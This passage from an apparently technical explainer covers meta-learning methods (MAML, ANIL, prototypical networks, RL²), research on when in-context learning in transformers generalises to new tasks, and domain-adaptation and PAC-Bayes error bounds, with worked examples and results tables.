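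| Starting point | Summed loss before adaptation | Summed loss after adaptation | New task (x + 50)² | New task (x − 200)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 46.3 | 5,101 | 419 | 996 | 2,536 |
| Reptile, 49.0 | 5,118 | 403 | 1,053 | 2,447 |
| MAML, 64.5 | 5,864 | 362 | 1,408 | 1,971 |

Of the three starting points, MAML's has the highest loss before adaptation and the lowest after it. But on a new task, its loss after adaptation is 41% higher than the pretrained starting point's if the task's minimum is at −50, and 22% lower if the minimum is at 200. The MAML starting point is therefore specialised to the two training tasks and the planned five steps, and whether it helps on an unfamiliar task depends on where that task's minimum is.

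In their own simulations, Huisman and colleagues found that MAML settled further to the right with 25 inner steps than with 5. They also tried a harder version, in which the second task's loss is a gentle slope, 2,750 − 5x, for all x up to 50. The first task's loss is much steeper there, so pretraining ended near the first task's minimum and failed on the second. With 25 inner steps, MAML settled near x = 85, from which it could reach both minima. With 5, it could also fail if training began on the gentle slope, because the inner loop was too short to reach the steeper part beyond it.

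### Learning by comparison and learning in memory

Two other families of methods learn a new task without gradient descent. The first uses the outer loop to train a network that turns images into lists of numbers, which are close together for images of the same class. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested three of these methods in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*. Matching networks compare a query image with every support image, prototypical networks compare it with the average of each class's support images, and relation networks train an extra network to make the comparison. To learn a new task, a prototypical network only has to compute the average for each class. Finn and colleagues note that such methods are hard to extend beyond classification, for example to reinforcement learning.

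The second family uses recurrent networks, which carry a memory, stored as a list of numbers, from one step to the next. The best-known example for reinforcement learning is RL², which Duan, Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2016 as "fast" reinforcement learning through "slow" reinforcement learning. In the slow part, the outer loop adjusts the network's weights over many tasks, such as different mazes. The fast part happens when the agent enters a new maze with its weights fixed. Its observations, actions and rewards change its memory, which persists across several attempts at the same maze, so a dead end on the first attempt can change its route on the second.

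In this kind of agent, the weights encode a learning procedure that no programmer wrote. The outer loop selects for reward on the training tasks, but this does not determine what aim the agent will pursue on other tasks. Language models also learn with fixed weights when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

Nichol and colleagues argue that MAML should cope better than recurrent learners with unfamiliar tasks, because it can always fall back on gradient descent. Finn and colleagues compared MAML with a memory-based network on 5-way, 1-shot Omniglot, using simple networks for both. MAML scored 89.7% and the memory-based network scored 82.8%, but the two results may come from different splits of the characters. The test characters also came from the same collection as the training ones, so the comparison provides little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

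### Does MAML learn fast or start with good features?

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested whether a MAML-trained network reorganises itself for each new task, as the name "fast adaptation" suggests. Their networks had four convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of an image, and a head. They trained the networks with MAML as usual, then froze some of the layers while adapting the networks to new tasks. The head always has to change, because its outputs stand for different classes in each task.

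Freezing all four convolutional layers during adaptation lowered miniImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. When the layers were free to adapt, their features hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a layer's output before and after adaptation was above 0.9 for each convolutional layer and below 0.5 for the head. The outer loop had already produced features that worked for new classes, so the inner loop mainly had to fit a new head.

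Raghu and colleagues then tested a variant called ANIL, for "almost no inner loop", in which only the head adapts, both in training and in testing. It scored 46.7% and 61.5% on the same two tests, and each training step ran 1.7 times as fast as MAML's. They also removed the head from ANIL-trained networks and classified each query image by its similarity to the support images. This scored 48.0% and 62.2% without adapting any weights. On these benchmarks, MAML behaves much like transfer learning with frozen features.

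Raghu and colleagues worked mainly with Omniglot and miniImageNet, where the new classes resemble the old ones. Reusing features may work less well when the new classes do not resemble the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a variant that adapts the features and freezes the head, outperformed MAML and ANIL on datasets different from the one used for meta-learning.

### Fine-tuning against meta-learning

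If MAML mostly reuses features, ordinary pretraining might produce features that are just as good. In this literature, "fine-tuning" usually means linear probing, which trains only a new linear head on the support set.

Early comparisons made fine-tuning look weak. Finn and colleagues reported figures from an earlier paper, in which a fine-tuning baseline reached 28.9% accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet with one example per class and 49.8% with five. Chen and colleagues suspected that such baselines had been poorly trained. They compared fine-tuning with five few-shot methods under the same conditions, training all of them on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images. These alterations alone raised the accuracy of their fine-tuning baseline from 54.5% to 62.5% with five examples per class.

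They also used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The table shows 5-way accuracy for fine-tuning and for MAML.

| Training and test images | Network | Examples per class | Fine-tuning | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, new classes | 4 layers | 1 | 42.1% | 46.5% |
| miniImageNet, new classes | 4 layers | 5 | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| CUB, new species | 4 layers | 1 | 47.1% | 54.7% |
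| CUB, new species | 4 layers | 5 | 64.2% | 75.8% |
| Trained on miniImageNet, tested on CUB | 18 layers | 5 | 65.6% | 51.3% |

The last row reports a test with a real change of domain. According to *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019), miniImageNet's 64 training classes include only three kinds of bird, none of which appears in CUB. Fine-tuning beat all the meta-learning methods in this test, including prototypical networks at 62.0%. Chen and colleagues explain that every support set in meta-training came from the same dataset, so the methods had learned to adapt only to classes of that kind.

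The row also differs from the others in network size, so the table alone can't show how much of the reversal comes from the change of domain. When Chen and colleagues kept the network at 18 layers, fine-tuning still did relatively better as the domains became more different. They also found that deeper networks shrank the gaps between methods on CUB. Part of MAML's deficit came from adapting too little, since it improved significantly when they allowed 100 gradient steps on each new task instead of a few.

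Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, found that fine-tuning could also match or beat meta-learning on familiar data. They merged all the training tasks into one ordinary classification problem, trained a 12-layer network on it, froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to each new support set. Their main table lists MAML with a much smaller network, so MetaOptNet, a meta-learning method that used the same 12-layer design, is a fairer comparison. The two methods were about equally accurate on miniImageNet. With one example per class, the simple method scored 62.0% and MetaOptNet 62.6%. With five, they scored 79.6% and 78.6%. The simple method led by about 3 to 4 points on tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark whose test classes belong to different broad categories from its training classes.

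Tian and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network on part of ImageNet and tested it on the ten datasets of the Meta-Dataset benchmark, which range from fungi to traffic signs. Its accuracy averaged 68.0%. The best earlier results on each dataset, drawn from seven methods and three kinds of network, averaged 60.9%. The simple method scored lower only on aircraft, with 63.1% against 68.7%.

These results appear to conflict with Raghu and colleagues' finding that ordinary classification produced worse features than MAML (39.7% against 48.4% on 5-way, 1-shot miniImageNet, using the similarity rule). Network size can't be the whole reason, since Tian and colleagues reached 55.3% on the same benchmark with a four-layer network. But that network was wider, was trained differently, and used a fitted classifier instead of the similarity rule. Differences of several points between methods can evidently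 come from choices unrelated to meta-learning.

Tian and colleagues think MAML may still be preferable outside image classification, such as in reinforcement learning. Their shortcut works because separate image tasks can merge into one larger classification problem, which is impossible when tasks have conflicting answers, as with the sine waves.

### Why the ranking might depend on the task

Huisman and colleagues explain the pattern by what each method trains for, as in the two-task example. Pretraining has to separate all the training classes at once, which favours broad features. MAML trains only for performance after a few gradient steps on a small support set, so narrower features are enough if they allow quick adaptation to tasks of the same kind. If this explanation is right, MAML should do better on familiar tasks and fine-tuning on unfamiliar ones.

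They tested the idea on miniImageNet and CUB, training on each dataset and testing on both, with networks of 4, 10 and 18 layers. Several results supported it. When they trained MAML with more support examples per class, its accuracy on 1-shot tasks fell, so its starting weights were specialised to the amount of data as well as to the kind of image. Replacing the learned head with a random one before adaptation also lowered accuracy, and extra gradient steps didn't fully restore it. To measure how broad the features were, they froze each network and trained a new head to separate all the test classes at once. Pretrained features did best in every setting, and MAML's features became less useful as the networks got deeper.

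However, broader features did not reliably accompany better few-shot performance. Across the three methods, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.07 to 0.53, depending on the datasets. Within fine-tuning alone it was strong in three of the four settings, but for MAML it was strongly negative in two of them. Each correlation is based on only three network designs, and Huisman and colleagues advise the utmost care in interpreting them. With the four-layer network, MAML had the best few-shot accuracy in all four settings, including the two with a change of dataset. Whether fine-tuning performs best therefore depends on the size of the network as well as on whether the images are unfamiliar.

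All of these experiments used small image benchmarks, and most of the networks were tiny compared with current pretrained models. The results support specialisation as a plausible explanation for MAML's failures on unfamiliar images, but a developer can't use them to predict which method will do better on a given task. Huisman and colleagues propose choosing the method by measuring the distance between a new task and the training tasks, but leave that measure to future work.

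## Learning from examples in the prompt

Episodic training requires a developer to cut a dataset into many small tasks. Language models can learn a new task from a few examples even though nobody arranged their training text in this way. If a prompt lists "maison" and "chat" with their English translations and ends with "chien", a capable model will answer "dog" without any change to its weights.

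Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this ability in-context learning and tested it in GPT-3, usually with 10 to 100 examples per prompt. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The facts had to come from pretraining, so the examples probably taught it little more than what kind of answer to give. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from training.

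### How text prediction produces a learner

In pretraining, a language model learns to give a high probability to the next token of a text. Many texts repeat a small task. For example, a glossary pairs words with translations, and a worksheet sets many sums of the same kind. A model that works out the pattern from the first entries predicts the later ones better, so gradient descent favours weights that do this. Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers let each token draw on the tokens before it, so the model can use earlier entries to predict later ones.

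*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) argues that next-word prediction could in this way lead a model to develop a learning procedure within its computations. Brown and colleagues describe the result as meta-learning, with pretraining as the outer loop and an inner loop that runs while the model reads a prompt. As with RL² but unlike MAML, no programmer wrote the inner loop, and here nobody chose the training tasks either.

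The distinction between transfer learning and meta-learning is therefore less clear in current models. A single model has typically been pretrained on broad text, fine-tuned on instructions and trained further on human feedback, and it then learns in context from each prompt. Fine-tuning on instructions has also improved in-context learning. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, deliberately trained a pretrained language model to learn in context by fine-tuning it on prompts built from a collection of 142 text datasets. The gains were especially large when the new task came from a different domain than the training tasks, and diverse training tasks were important for achieving them.

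### Linear regression as a test case

Nobody has a list of the tasks in a language model's training text, so it is hard to tell whether a given task is new to the model. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on tasks they generated themselves. Each task was a linear function y = w·x, where w is a list of 20 random numbers. Each prompt contained pairs of x and y from one function, followed by a new x, and the model had to predict the matching y.

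The model had 9.5 million weights and saw 32 million functions in training. After 40 examples of an unseen function, its average squared error was 0.0006, compared with about 1 for always answering zero. Memory of the training functions cannot explain this, because using the best match among them would give an error of about 0.2. The model reached a similar error when it trained on only 10,000 functions, where the best match would give about 0.5.

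### Choosing a known task or fitting a new one

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks, M, and added noise with variance σ² to each y. They compared the transformer's predictions with two formulas.

- **The chooser** gives the lowest expected loss when every task is one of the M training tasks. It averages their weights, ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²). A training task that fits the examples well gets a large share.
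- **Ridge regression** gives the lowest expected loss when w can be any list of numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1. It fits the examples directly and pulls the answer towards zero to allow for noise. With a single input number, it gives ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

Suppose training covered only the slopes 1 and −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the true slope of a new task is 0.5. The prompt has one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5.

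1. A slope of 1 predicts y = 1 and misses by 0.5, so its weight is exp(−0.25/0.5) = 0.607.
2. A slope of −1 predicts y = −1 and misses by 1.5, so its weight is exp(−2.25/0.5) = 0.011.
3. Divided by their total, the weights are 98.2% and 1.8%. The chooser predicts a slope of 0.982 − 0.018, or about 0.96.
4. Ridge regression predicts 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

The table adds two more cases, again with examples that happen to lie exactly on the true line.

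| True slope | Examples at x = 1 | Chooser | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (new task) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new task) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 1 (training task) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Extra examples from the new task increase the chooser's confidence in the wrong slope. But the chooser is more accurate than ridge regression on a training task, so minimising the training loss should make a model behave more like the chooser.

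### How many training tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on prompts of up to 16 examples, with 8 numbers in each w. When M was at most about 64, the transformers behaved like the chooser, performing well on training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

The effect of extra training reversed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more prompts from the same tasks made the model more like the chooser and worse on new tasks. Above it, they made the model more like ridge regression and better on new tasks, even though the chooser would have had a lower training loss. The threshold was lower for a smaller transformer, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled.

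Theoretical results partly agree with these findings. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are 10 training tasks and falls steadily when there are 100. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a simplified model of text and predicts that, above a diversity threshold, the model learns the general solution first but eventually switches to a specialised one. Raventós and colleagues saw no such switch above their threshold when they trained the smaller transformer four times as long. The theory also predicts that the general solution lasts longer with more diversity, so the switch might still come with further training.

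### Tasks from outside the training range

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead trained on one region of the task space and tested on the rest. Each w was a vector of ten numbers with length 1, so it was a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. For each transformer, all training tasks lay within a fixed angle of one pole. Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers with angles from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere) and used 50 examples per prompt.

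Transformers trained on angles below about 120° did well only inside the training region. When trained on larger angles, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy examples, the transition came at about 135°. Changing the number of layers or the length of w did not move the transition.

In ten dimensions, a region extending 120° from the pole holds about 94% of the sphere's surface, rather than the two-thirds the angle might suggest, because most points lie nearly at right angles to the pole. A region extending 135° holds more than 99%. The models generalised to tasks as much as 60° away from any training task, but only after training had covered most of the sphere. Training on half of it was not enough.

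Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models, varying the angle and the number of distinct tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks for the size of the region failed on new tasks even inside it. Models trained on many tasks in a narrow region succeeded only inside it, while those trained on many widely spread tasks succeeded everywhere. The paper also cites studies in which transformers failed on other kinds of shift: a new distribution of x, a new kind of relation between x and y, and tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

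### Alignment between pretraining and test tasks

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear regression when pretraining and test tasks vary in different directions. One part of the error measures the misalignment between the two sets of tasks. For each direction, it multiplies the variance of the test tasks by a penalty, which is largest where the pretraining tasks varied least.

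A simpler measure, which Letey and colleagues use as an analogy, divides the test variance by the pretraining variance in each direction and averages the results. Suppose the pretraining tasks have a variance of 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another.

- Test tasks with the same variances score (1.8/1.8 + 0.2/0.2)/2 = 1.
- Test tasks with the variances swapped score (0.2/1.8 + 1.8/0.2)/2 = 4.6.
- Test tasks that vary only in the first direction, with a variance of 2, score (2/1.8 + 0)/2 = 0.56.

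Tasks that lie entirely in the direction pretraining emphasised get the lowest score. The full measure also accounts for noise and for the limited numbers of tasks and examples. Letey and colleagues tested it on a two-layer transformer closer to those in real use, and its rank correlation with the error was 0.99. Three alternative measures had correlations between 0.39 and 0.98.

The formula also implies that more diversity does not always help. More pretraining tasks lowered the error on well-aligned test tasks but could raise it on poorly aligned ones. Matching the pretraining distribution to the test distribution was not always best either. With few pretraining tasks, concentrating them on the main directions could work better than spreading them thinly across every direction.

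### Meta-training on many small datasets

Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, tested whether more varied training data helps with real images. They used 30 datasets from ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. In each task, the transformer read five labelled images from each of five classes, then classified a new image. They left out one domain at a time and trained on the other nine. Accuracy on the missing domain rose as the number of training datasets increased from 9 to 18 to 27, but the gains were modest for microscopy, manufacturing and text recognition.

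To separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images, the researchers trained models on three versions of the collection, all without the text-recognition datasets, and tested them on datasets from outside the collection. Random guessing scores 20%.

| Training data | Birds (CUB) | Satellite images (EuroSat) | Skin lesions (ISIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer classes | 62.2% | 63.7% | 25.7% |
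| More classes, same number of images in each | 88.9% | 78.4% | 31.4% |
| More classes and more images | 90.4% | 79.3% | 31.7% |
| ImageNet | 79.6% | 56.7% | 27.9% |

Adding classes helped far more than adding images to existing classes. But the training collection included animals and satellite images, so the first two columns do not measure performance in an unfamiliar domain. The results on skin lesions, which are more relevant to a hospital, are poor. ImageNet shares many classes with CIFAR-fs, one of the other test sets, and gave the best result there (85.3% against 79.0% at most). The transformer also received its image features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so some of its skill came from ordinary transfer learning.

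### From small models to large ones

Variety among training tasks mattered for regression, images and text, so it probably matters for large language models too. The numerical thresholds do not carry over, since the threshold changed even between two small transformers. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to divide a text collection into tasks or measure their diversity. A developer therefore cannot check whether a language model's training tasks were diverse enough to pass the threshold.

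Researchers also disagree about how far in-context learning generalises. According to *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), many studies of linear regression describe in-context learning as robust to distribution shift, while a recent study of language data found that it generally succeeds only within the training distribution. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2-style transformer on mathematical functions. On unfamiliar functions, it tended to apply whichever kind of training function gave a low error on the prompt, much as the chooser does with slopes.

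*CL-bench* (2026) offers more direct evidence about large models. Its 1,899 tasks require knowledge that models must get from the prompt because they did not learn it in pretraining. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page gives fictional legal systems and invented game rules as examples. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models in the original evaluation, solved 23.7% of the tasks. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 0.9% on a sample of 1,000 tasks without the supplied material, so nearly all of its success depended on the prompt. Newer models may do better. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures to requirements, such as local rules and formats, that are scattered through the supplied material and not stated in the question.

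### Behaviour that changes during use

Fine-tuning produces new weights, which a developer can test before anyone uses them. In-context learning involves no training run, so there is no new version to test. In the regression example, the same ridge regression formula gives a slope of 0.40 after one example with y = 0.5 and −0.40 after one with y = −0.5. A language model's behaviour can likewise change whenever a user, a document or an earlier message adds to the prompt. Examples in a prompt can induce broad misbehaviour.

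Some systems rely on in-context learning to improve with experience. *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark from the company Snorkel AI, measures whether systems improve over a sequence of related tasks. In a mid-2026 ranking, a system using in-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first out of 12.

A hospital might give a language model its recent X-ray reports as examples for writing new ones. If a new group of doctors words its reports differently, the model's output could change overnight even though its weights stay the same. The hospital could keep a fixed set of examples and test the model with them, or let the examples change and check the reports as the model produces them.

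## What can be guaranteed when the data or the task changes

The single-task guarantee applies only to new examples from the training distribution. A hospital that buys a pneumonia classifier trained elsewhere needs an error bound that holds for its own patients. Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known bound of this kind, for binary classifiers. It covers a model trained on one distribution and used on another without further training, so fine-tuning and meta-learning need their own bounds.

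### A bound for changed data

Let S be the source distribution and T the target distribution, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the share of wrong answers that model h gives in each. Then every model h in the set of candidates H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

- The divergence, d(S, T), compares the films at the two hospitals without using their labels. Any two candidate models disagree on some share of the source films and some share of the target films. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs of candidates.
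- The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single candidate can reach. It is small if one model could do well at both hospitals.

The divergence ignores differences between films that could not affect any candidate model's output. A general measure of the distance between two distributions would count those differences too, and Ben-David and colleagues note that nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample.

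The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the candidate that reaches λ.

1. If h is wrong about a target film, then either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target films.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½d(S, T) higher than the rate at which they disagree on source films.
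3. If h and h* disagree about a source film, one of them is wrong. Their disagreement rate on source films is therefore at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

If a classifier misclassifies 5% of source films, half the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, then its target error is at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.19. The actual error could be anywhere from 0 to 19%.

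Now suppose the two hospitals have identical films but opposite labels. The divergence is 0, but a model that is wrong about a share e of the source films is wrong about 1 − e of the target films. The two errors always add up to 1, so λ is 1 for any set of candidates. The bound is then at least 1 and gives no information. Examining the films more closely would not help, because a model that is right about every source film would be wrong about every target film.

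Smaller labelling differences also raise λ. If two hospitals have identical films but label 10% of them differently, any model must be wrong about each of those films at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 0.10. Zech and colleagues used three X-ray collections, each labelled by a different method, and this difference would not have shown up in the divergence.

### Estimating the divergence

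A developer can estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell source films from target films. If the best classifier misclassifies a fraction e of an equal mix of the two, the estimate of half the divergence is 1 − 2e. This is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing, 0.10 if it misclassifies 45% of the films, and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, with linear classifiers that used counts of 1,600 common words and word pairs. The main task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The estimated divergence correlated well with the error when a classifier trained on one kind of product was applied to another, so it can help a developer choose between sources. It was less useful for calculating the bound. For classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews and applied to clothing reviews,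 the distance term alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of guessing.

The bound can be worse for X-rays, because a network can identify the hospital from a film almost perfectly, as in the Zech study. If the set of candidates includes such a network, half the divergence is close to 1 and the bound is useless, even though pneumonia classifiers kept much of their accuracy when moved between those hospitals.

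Two shortcuts can also make the estimated divergence too small, so it cannot support a guarantee. First, the method requires the classifier with the lowest possible error, but finding it is computationally infeasible in general, even among linear classifiers, so the estimate relies on an approximation. Second, the definition calls for classifiers built from disagreements between pairs of candidates, but Ben-David and colleagues used single candidates.

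The same theory gives a rule for developers who have some labelled target data and can train on a weighted mix of source and target examples. With linear classifiers like those above and a fairly distant source, the error bound is lowest with no source data once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples. This threshold comes from an approximate formula, so it is only a rough guide. Beyond it, any amount of source data adds more error by differing from the target data than it removes by enlarging the training set. In the review experiments, target data alone also worked best once there was enough of it.

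### Why λ needs labelled target data

Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible for product reviews because they judged that a single classifier that gives positive words positive weight should work for every product. Measuring λ would have required target labels, since it depends on how well a classifier does on the target. They point out that a developer with enough target labels to measure λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

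A better method cannot remove the need for labels or assumptions. In *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, Feng and Tian (2024) give an example with inputs on a line. Source and target points alternate at very small intervals, and each candidate model outputs "yes" up to some threshold and "no" beyond it. The divergence between source and target is close to zero because almost any stretch of the line contains similar shares of the source points and the target points.

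All the source points have the label "no". The target points are either all "no" or all "yes", and in both cases one candidate model labels them perfectly. The developer sees the same labelled source points and unlabelled target points in both cases, so any model they train will be wrong about at least half the target points in one case or the other. With a few target labels, the developer could tell which case applies.

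This is covariate shift, which is hard to handle here because the source contains none of the target's points. A hospital can check whether its films resemble the source films, but no statistical test can verify covariate shift itself, because such a test would need target labels, as Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) stress in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*.

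### Are the bounds too loose to use?

The figure of 0.19 above assumed that the developer knew the divergence exactly. With a finite sample, the full theorem adds a correction of

4√( (2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each setting, δ is the accepted chance of failure and v is the VC dimension of the candidates. The VC dimension measures flexibility: it is the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. For the linear review classifiers it is 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each kind of product and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 98 million reviews of each kind. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was much too small for meaningful numerical results.

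The bound can be loose even with unlimited data. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, consider a set with only one candidate. If that candidate errs on 20% of films and the two hospitals are identical, the bound is 0.20 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.60, which counts the same error three times. Their own bound gives 0.20 in this case and also works for other losses, such as those for predicting a quantity. However, it includes the best candidate's target error, and measuring that again requires target labels.

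Feng and Tian give another example. The source covers the numbers from 0 to 2 evenly, the target covers those from 0 to 1, and the correct answer changes at ½. Numbers from 0 to 1 are twice as common in the target as in the source, so the target error can be at most twice the source error. A model with 1% source error therefore has at most 2% target error, but the bound allows 51% because it adds half the divergence, 0.50, to the source error. The divergence is also the same in both directions, although a classifier trained on patients of all ages may well transfer better to children than one trained on children would to all ages.

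Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 bounds on a model's error when the data changes, and found that none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. They then tested four bounds on neural networks, using one task with handwritten digits and one with X-rays. They chose favourable conditions, in which an image's label did not depend on whether it came from the source or the target data, and every kind of target image also occurred in the source. All four bounds were above 1 on both tasks, so they gave no information, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

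Breitholtz and Johansson made some of the bounds tight by changing how they accounted for the network's flexibility. They measured how far training had moved the weights from a starting point, which they chose by training briefly on part of the data. The tightest bound they could compute used importance weighting, which counts a source example more heavily if it is more typical of the target. This partly answers the objection, but only for small networks and under the two favourable assumptions. In most other cases, the theory is more useful for choosing a source and identifying what must be true for transfer to work than for guaranteeing an error rate.

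### Bounds for fine-tuned models

The new method belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds, which also suit fine-tuning. Instead of one setting of the weights, they consider a cloud of settings around it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of the cloud satisfies

expected error ≤ (1/γ) × training error + (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m).

Here m is the number of labelled examples, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer fixes in advance, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the final cloud is from the starting one. KL is very large for a network trained from random weights, because the network soon moves a long way, but a pretrained model may need to move much less.

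If γ = ½, δ = 0.05 and the hospital wants the second term to be at most 0.10, KL can be at most about 2 with 100 labelled films and about 497 with 10,000. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) uses this relationship to explain why fine-tuning on short financial records improves little on the pretrained model. Short records contain too little data to justify moving far from that model.

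The starting point must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. If a model's pretraining data included the hospital's films, the calculation is invalid. Someone who only downloads the weights often cannot check whether the films were included. The bound also needs labelled target data and covers only new examples from the same target distribution.

Keeping fine-tuned weights close to the pretrained ones limits overfitting but may exclude every good model for the target. An appendix to *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) analyses this trade-off for weights kept within a fixed distance of the pretrained ones. Its bound on the loss from excluding good models depends on how much the pretraining and fine-tuning distributions differ. *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2026) likewise derives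 a guarantee for fine-tuning a transformer that includes a gap between the two domains. The gap disappears when the distributions are the same, in which case fine-tuning is unnecessary.

Numerical generalisation bounds are improving for limited kinds of fine-tuning. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports bounds that were consistently tighter than earlier analytical ones with valid proofs, across different numbers of training steps and examples. One test involved training a new head on the language model Gemma-4-E2B to detect hate speech in tweets. Limiting the size of the gradients during training made the bound tighter. These results do not yet provide a guarantee for a fully fine-tuned language model that performs many tasks.

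### When tasks come from a distribution

A guarantee for meta-learning has to cover new tasks as well as new examples. Baxter proved one for tasks drawn from a fixed distribution, which he calls the environment. The learner draws n tasks from the environment and m examples of each, then looks for features that suit all n tasks. If n and m are both large enough, those features will probably also suit new tasks from the same environment, on average.

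The number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to

a + b/n,

where a is the cost of learning one task when good features are already known, and b reflects the cost of finding those features. All the tasks share the second cost. Suppose a = 100 and b = 100,000, ignoring constants. One task alone needs 100,100 examples. With 1,000 tasks, each needs only 100 + 100 = 200, so 200,000 examples in total teach 1,000 tasks. If the features are simple and most of the difficulty lies in the individual heads, b is small and sharing saves almost nothing.

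Those 200 examples per task are enough to do well on the 1,000 training tasks. A guarantee about new tasks requires on the order of b training tasks, or about 100,000 here. Baxter's *Learning Model Bias* (a short paper from the 1990s, posted online in 2019) calls this requirement "very large" but predicts that fewer tasks will be needed in practice, because the requirement comes from a worst-case analysis.

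The same paper includes a small experiment with strings of ten binary digits, each containing one to four 1s. Each task was a yes-or-no question whose answer depended only on the number of 1s. A network trained on one task with 131 examples learned it perfectly, but its features did not separate strings with two, three and four 1s, because that task didn't require it. A network trained on 13 tasks, with 31 examples of each, learned features that separated all four groups.

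The guarantee fails if the environment changes. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2020) gives the example of a health app meta-trained on one population and used in another with different health profiles. Its bounds include an extra term for the difference between the two environments, much as the Ben-David bound does for two sets of films.

Guarantees for in-context learning have a similar limit. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) allows task frequencies to change after pretraining, but its theory assumes that every test task was possible under the pretraining distribution. In its simulations, the numbers that define a pretraining task lie between −1 and 1, so the theory covers test tasks with numbers between 0 and 1 but not between 1 and 2.

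### Average error and worst-case error

Even if the environment stays the same, the guarantee covers only average error across tasks. Suppose a diagnostic model handles 100 tasks, one for each disease. It errs 2% of the time on 95 of them and 62% of the time on the other 5, which is worse than a coin toss. Its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 62% = 5%, the same as that of a model that errs 5% of the time on every disease.

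Baxter notes that his theorem does not rule out very bad performance on some tasks, but that a simple inequality limits how common such tasks can be. The share of tasks with an error of at least g is at most the average error divided by g. With an average of 5%, at most 10% of tasks can have an error of 50% or more. The inequality doesn't identify those tasks, and they may become more common. For example, a model with an error of 62% on five of 100 equally common diseases and 2% on the others has an average error of 5%. If those five diseases came to make up half of all cases, the average would rise to 32%.

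Worst-case meta-learning minimises the highest loss on any training task instead of the total. For MAML, the sum over tasks becomes a maximum:

maxᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)).

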